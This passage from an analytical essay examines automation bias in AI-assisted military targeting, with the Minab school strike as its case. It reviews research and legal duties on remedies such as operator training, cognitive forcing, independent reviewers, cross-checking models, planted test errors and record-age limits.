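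The Army says the operator course will help commanders make better-informed decisions faster. Its announcement mentions no test of whether graduates catch more of the software's mistakes. The Army could run one cheaply by showing the same planted errors to soldiers who have taken the course and soldiers still waiting for a place, then comparing how many each group rejects.

The closest research to that test is a 2000 aviation study in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who had received different instructions before working with automated aids. Training about automation bias reduced errors of commission, so people followed fewer wrong directions, but it did not reduce errors of omission. A likely reason is that trained people can question a wrong direction but have nothing to question when the display is blank. Such training might therefore have done little to help the Central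 Command staff who reportedly assumed an old record was sound because Maven did not flag it.

General training in AI also leaves people vulnerable to its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. All of them had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Those who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their reasoning, while those who received deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Because only half of the second group's cases contained errors, the drop on those cases was presumably about twice the difference between these averages. The trial had no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether the course helped. The West Point study has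 a similar limitation, because Kahn and colleagues could not separate the effect of the cadets' training from that of their other differences from the public.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, had people classify images of fictitious tissue samples with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. Telling people how often the AI was wrong reduced their tendency to follow its errors more than telling them how often it was right did. By the same logic, a detector's display might read "wrong about 38 times in 100 at this score" instead of "62%".

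Even with the warnings, people who had AI help in the third experiment made more errors than people who worked alone. People could do the task well without the AI, so they had little to gain from its help. An analyst with 4,000 reports to read has more to gain from AI help, even if that help is flawed.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Cognitive forcing functions are features that interrupt quick acceptance and make a person reason about the case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces them to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and a rule that a doctor must name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. Pfaff's call for formal dissent in intelligence work is a slower version of the same idea.

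Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. In the forcing designs, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. These three designs did about equally well, and the table combines them.

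| Picking the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but overall accuracy was almost the same, at 57% compared with 56% when people saw the advice immediately. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. For the other questions, these averages imply that people were right about 72% of the time when they saw the advice immediately and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. Thinking harder apparently also led them to reject some good advice. At those approximate rates, forcing improves overall accuracy if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time and reduces it if the AI is right more often. Forcing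 could still be worthwhile with a very accurate targeting system, because a wrongful strike may do far more harm than a missed one.

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Most of the improvement came from people who enjoy demanding mental work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding mental work. A targeting officer who is tired at the end of a shift may respond as they did, whatever the officer's personality.

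If an operator has 40 recommendations to clear in an hour, a 30-second delay before each one takes up 20 minutes. The delay is useful only if the operator can examine the evidence while waiting, instead of just watching a progress bar.

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They conclude that explanations often fail to improve decisions and that getting people to verify AI advice is the most promising remedy. They also note that people who are asked for their own judgement first may become complacent if the AI then agrees. For example, an analyst may record a lorry carrying a pipe as a launcher. If the pipe causes the detector to make the same mistake, the analyst will feel confirmed.

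Judging first is also impractical when the software's job is to search. An analyst cannot look through a day of drone video before seeing the 30 vehicles that the model flagged. The software could still hide each flagged vehicle's label and score until the analyst has identified it. That would keep the analyst's judgment of false alarms partly independent of the model, but it would not recover a launcher that the model missed.

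### Showing how old the evidence is

Showing an item's age helps only if someone acts on it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, summarise a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst's account from a Sky documentary. The analyst alleges that internal rules required staff to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years, but that many records went years without review. The analyst also says that staff had fully developed only a small fraction of the potential targets in Iran. If the account is accurate, the agency had a time limit for its evidence but did not enforce it.

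Software could enforce that limit. It might mark a record amber after three years and, after five, block it from strike lists until someone attached a recent image and signed for it. A block is stronger than a warning that a commander can dismiss, as CNN's sources say happened before the Minab strike. But it would fail if staff could reset the date without opening the image, and under pressure some would.

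Interface design also affects how much work it takes to check the AI's output. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI was less work than solving the problem alone. For a building on a target list, the display could show the newest image next to the one used to label it, so that the operator would see any wall or football pitch added since without having to search. A single overall score makes checking harder. In one study that Romeo and Conti review, people choosing job candidates spent less time verifying the details when a dashboard combined skills, education and personality into one figure.

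### Why two reviewers may be little better than one

Organisations often answer the risk of a careless approval by adding another approver. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the software's errors. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss the same error is

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%

If they always miss the same errors, the figure is 20%, and the organisation has paid for a second salary without catching anything more. Real pairs fall between these extremes. For two reviewers who each miss a share *m*, the share that both miss is

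*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent reviewers to 1 for complete dependence. With *m* at 20% and *ρ* at 0.5, both reviewers miss 12% of errors, three times as many as the independent calculation promises.

Sharing a display can produce this correlation even if the reviewers never speak. Suppose 15 of 100 errors cannot be seen on the screen because the evidence against them is in another database. Both reviewers will miss all 15. If each also overlooks five of the other 85 at random, each has a miss rate of 20%, but about 15 errors still get past both. Two officers reading "IRGC facility" beside the same coordinates in Minab would have been in this position. A second officer with a civilian map and no label would have had a much better chance of catching the error.

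People can also check less when they know somebody else is checking, which psychologists call social loafing. In Skitka and colleagues' experiment, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow the aid's wrong directions and to miss events it had not flagged. In other research on shared monitoring, each partner checked the automation less than a person working alone did, and the two together did not check it significantly more often than that person.

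A machine partner seems to have the same effect. According to the British Psychological Society, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some believed that a robot had already inspected the boards. Talking Logistics' *“Social Loafing” in Human-Robot Teams* (2023) reports that, of five defects the robot had missed, its partners found an average of 3.3, while people working alone found 4.2. A targeting officer who knows that Maven now looks for old records could become less careful in the same way.

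A second reviewer is most useful when they have different evidence, have not seen the first decision and are responsible for a particular question, such as who uses a building. This takes more time than adding a second signature. If two people each spend five minutes per recommendation, reviewing 40 recommendations takes almost seven hours of combined working time.

### Checks by a separate model

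A second model can check every item without fatigue. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases alongside recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light colour for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three language models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

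The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. It probably also overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had written the errors into ChatGPT's output, and there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. When a model makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because its training data contained few excavators, models trained on similar data may make it too, which would turn the light green.

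Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested another arrangement with 70 clinicians, in which the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis before the AI wrote a synthesis of the two. Neither started from the other's answer. Similarly, an agent in Tsegai and colleagues' triage system challenges a verdict without seeing the reasoning behind it. A possible weakness of the synthesis is that the AI summarises a disagreement in which it is one of the two parties. An intelligence service that used this method would do better to display both judgements unedited.

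The models also need separate inputs. If a database wrongly lists a school as a naval building and three models receive that record, their agreement adds no information about the building.

### Measuring vigilance and limiting the pace

A supervisor can find out how carefully people check the AI's output by planting known errors in it. Airport security does something similar with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags. A security operations center could add old attack cases with a false "benign" verdict to the queue, and an imagery agency could remove the AI's box around a known launcher to see whether anyone finds it.

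Supervisors can use the share of planted errors that reviewers catch to estimate how many real errors they miss, which ordinary records don't show. Suppose reviewers reject 20 of a model's detections in a week and catch 20% of the planted errors. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, the model made about 20 ÷ 0.20 = 100 errors that week, and reviewers missed about 80. With few planted errors, the estimate is imprecise. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%, so supervisors would have to pool results across a team or over several months.

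Planted errors that are too obvious make every reviewer look vigilant, and reviewers may learn to recognise them. Planting errors in a live targeting system is also dangerous, because a false launcher that the reviewer misses could reach a firing unit. Testing on recorded missions is safer, although people may be more careful in a test than in an operation.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a written reason for agreement as well as for disagreement, and audit a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping. This may produce hundreds of entries that read "concur with system assessment". Requiring one fact that the operator found outside the recommendation would be more useful, because an auditor can check it. Telling people they are responsible is unlikely to be enough. Romeo and Conti found no empirical support for accountability as a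 remedy, and cite an experiment in which it had no significant effect.

A cap of 12 approvals per hour limits rushing by giving an operator five minutes for each recommendation instead of 90 seconds. The evidence that this prevents errors is mixed. Some studies in Romeo and Conti's review link time pressure to over-reliance, but *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that the effect may depend on the task. More time cannot help an operator whose screen lacks the contrary evidence. A unit could also meet the cap while still rushing, by approving all 12 recommendations in the first ten minutes of the hour. Recording which images and reports the operator opened would reveal this if someone checked the log.

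### The legal duty to verify a target

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but the duty is also part of customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified the treaty.

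*Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, an article by Natali Gbele for the law site Völkerrechtsblog, explains that "feasible" means practicable given the information, time and technical means then available. A commander who attacks from far away may rely on intelligence services but must still assess how reliable their information is. Gbele argues that when software filters or classifies that information, the commander must assess the software too. On this view, human approval of an inadequately tested system's output does not satisfy the duty.

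In Minab, journalists identified the school from public sources, so it is hard to see why a military with far better resources could not. Software strengthens this argument, because a commander can no longer easily call a search of public maps impracticable once a program can do it for every target in minutes.

Woodcock and Dorsey fear that the standard will loosen. If thousands of rapid strikes become normal, lawyers may judge a commander's precautions against that pace and excuse the commander for skipping checks there was no time to make. Whether lack of time excuses a skipped check should depend partly on who caused it. A ship's captain cannot control when a missile arrives, but a headquarters that decides to strike 1,000 targets on the first day creates its own time pressure.

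In the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), researcher Marta Bo writes that targeting platforms already have functions that flag the age of data and prompt further verification, and that failing to configure them correctly could itself breach the duty to take precautions. Bo wrote this in March, before reports that some users had wrongly expected Maven to flag old records and that Central Command later added more checks. Investigators would therefore need the system's settings and logs to establish whether the necessary functions were available on the day of the strike.

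Proving that a breach of the duty to verify is a war crime generally requires evidence of what someone intended or knew, though Bo notes that gross failures to verify can themselves be evidence of intent or knowledge. This is hard to prove when the records are secret. The law also sets no minimum number of minutes, images or reviewers for verification, so it protects people mainly through the procedures that armed forces write to comply with it.

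### Which rules cover decision-support software

US Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing, training in a system's limits and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Certain autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. But the 2023 directive covers only autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It would not normally cover software that recommends a building to a commander, who then orders an aircraft to attack it. Its scope is less clear when software cues targets for a particular weapon, because the two together may count as a semi-autonomous weapon.

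The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy is broader and covers decision support. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. Under it, states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can "mitigate the risk of automation bias". The declaration is voluntary, and the evidence that training prevents errors of omission is weak.

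The European Union's AI Act is binding and names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and that providers must enable awareness of this bias. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover a targeting platform. Even where the Act applies, the trained doctors' results suggest that awareness is a modest requirement.

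Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014, and the United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. An agreement on autonomous weapons would not cover software that only advises a person unless negotiators widen its scope.

American policy on civilian harm applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous. Instruction 3000.17, issued in 2023, sets out how the Pentagon should prevent and respond to such harm. The instruction remains in force despite staff cuts, according to *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the department had not fully implemented any of the 11 objectives in the action plan behind the instruction. A bill on responsible military AI would write part of this policy into law by requiring an office for civilian-harm work, but the office would still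 need enough analysts to check target lists.

### Do safeguards give up the speed that justified the system?

Armed forces buy targeting software partly because launchers move and opponents act quickly. If an officer must form an independent view, wait for another reviewer and write down a reason, the launcher may fire first. A safeguard that adds five minutes can lead to soldiers' deaths, and counting only the mistakes it prevents leaves those deaths out.

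Woodcock and Dorsey reply that friction is not inefficiency, because it gives people a chance to verify information, doubt it and assess whether an action is legal. Some delays do give them that chance, but waiting for a signature from someone who sees the same label gives them little. The value of a delay depends on what people can learn during it and what they may lose by waiting.

If five extra minutes of checking would prevent four wrongful strikes in every 100 proposed but let eight real launchers escape, the delay is worthwhile when a wrongful strike does more than twice as much harm as an escaped launcher. When the target is a building, the chance of escape is close to zero, so even a small chance of finding an error can justify a longer check. A security operations center (SOC) can often isolate a laptop before investigating, because an administrator can reconnect it an hour later.

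Adding reviewers can also preserve much of the speed. Reports of the number of targets US forces struck in the first four days of the Iran war range from nearly 2,000 (Gbele) to about 5,000 (Woodcock and Dorsey). Reviewing each target for ten minutes would have required four to nine people on duty around the clock. They would also have needed analysts to supply fresh evidence, which would cost more than the review itself.

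When staff are limited, commanders can allot time according to the stakes. If 100 hours are divided equally among 1,000 targets, each gets six minutes. If 700 are isolated military sites that need only two minutes each, more than 15 minutes remain for each of the other 300. Buçinca and colleagues similarly suggest reserving the most demanding interface designs for the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision.

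People might make some of this adjustment themselves. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with money at stake were more likely to override AI advice and more often correct. Without money at stake, participants withheld judgement 35% of the time when they had no advice but only 1% when they had it. Adding stakes raised the rate with advice only to 7%. Romeo and Conti also did not find that risk significantly influenced automation bias, so a headquarters would be unwise to assume that officers will slow down for dangerous cases without a rule requiring it.

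The sorting rule needs information that is independent of the labels in the official database. If software had sorted the Iranian targets by those labels, the Minab school would have counted as a military building and might have received the two-minute check. Sorting by the age of the record, or by what a civilian map showed within 100 metres, would have put the school among the 300.
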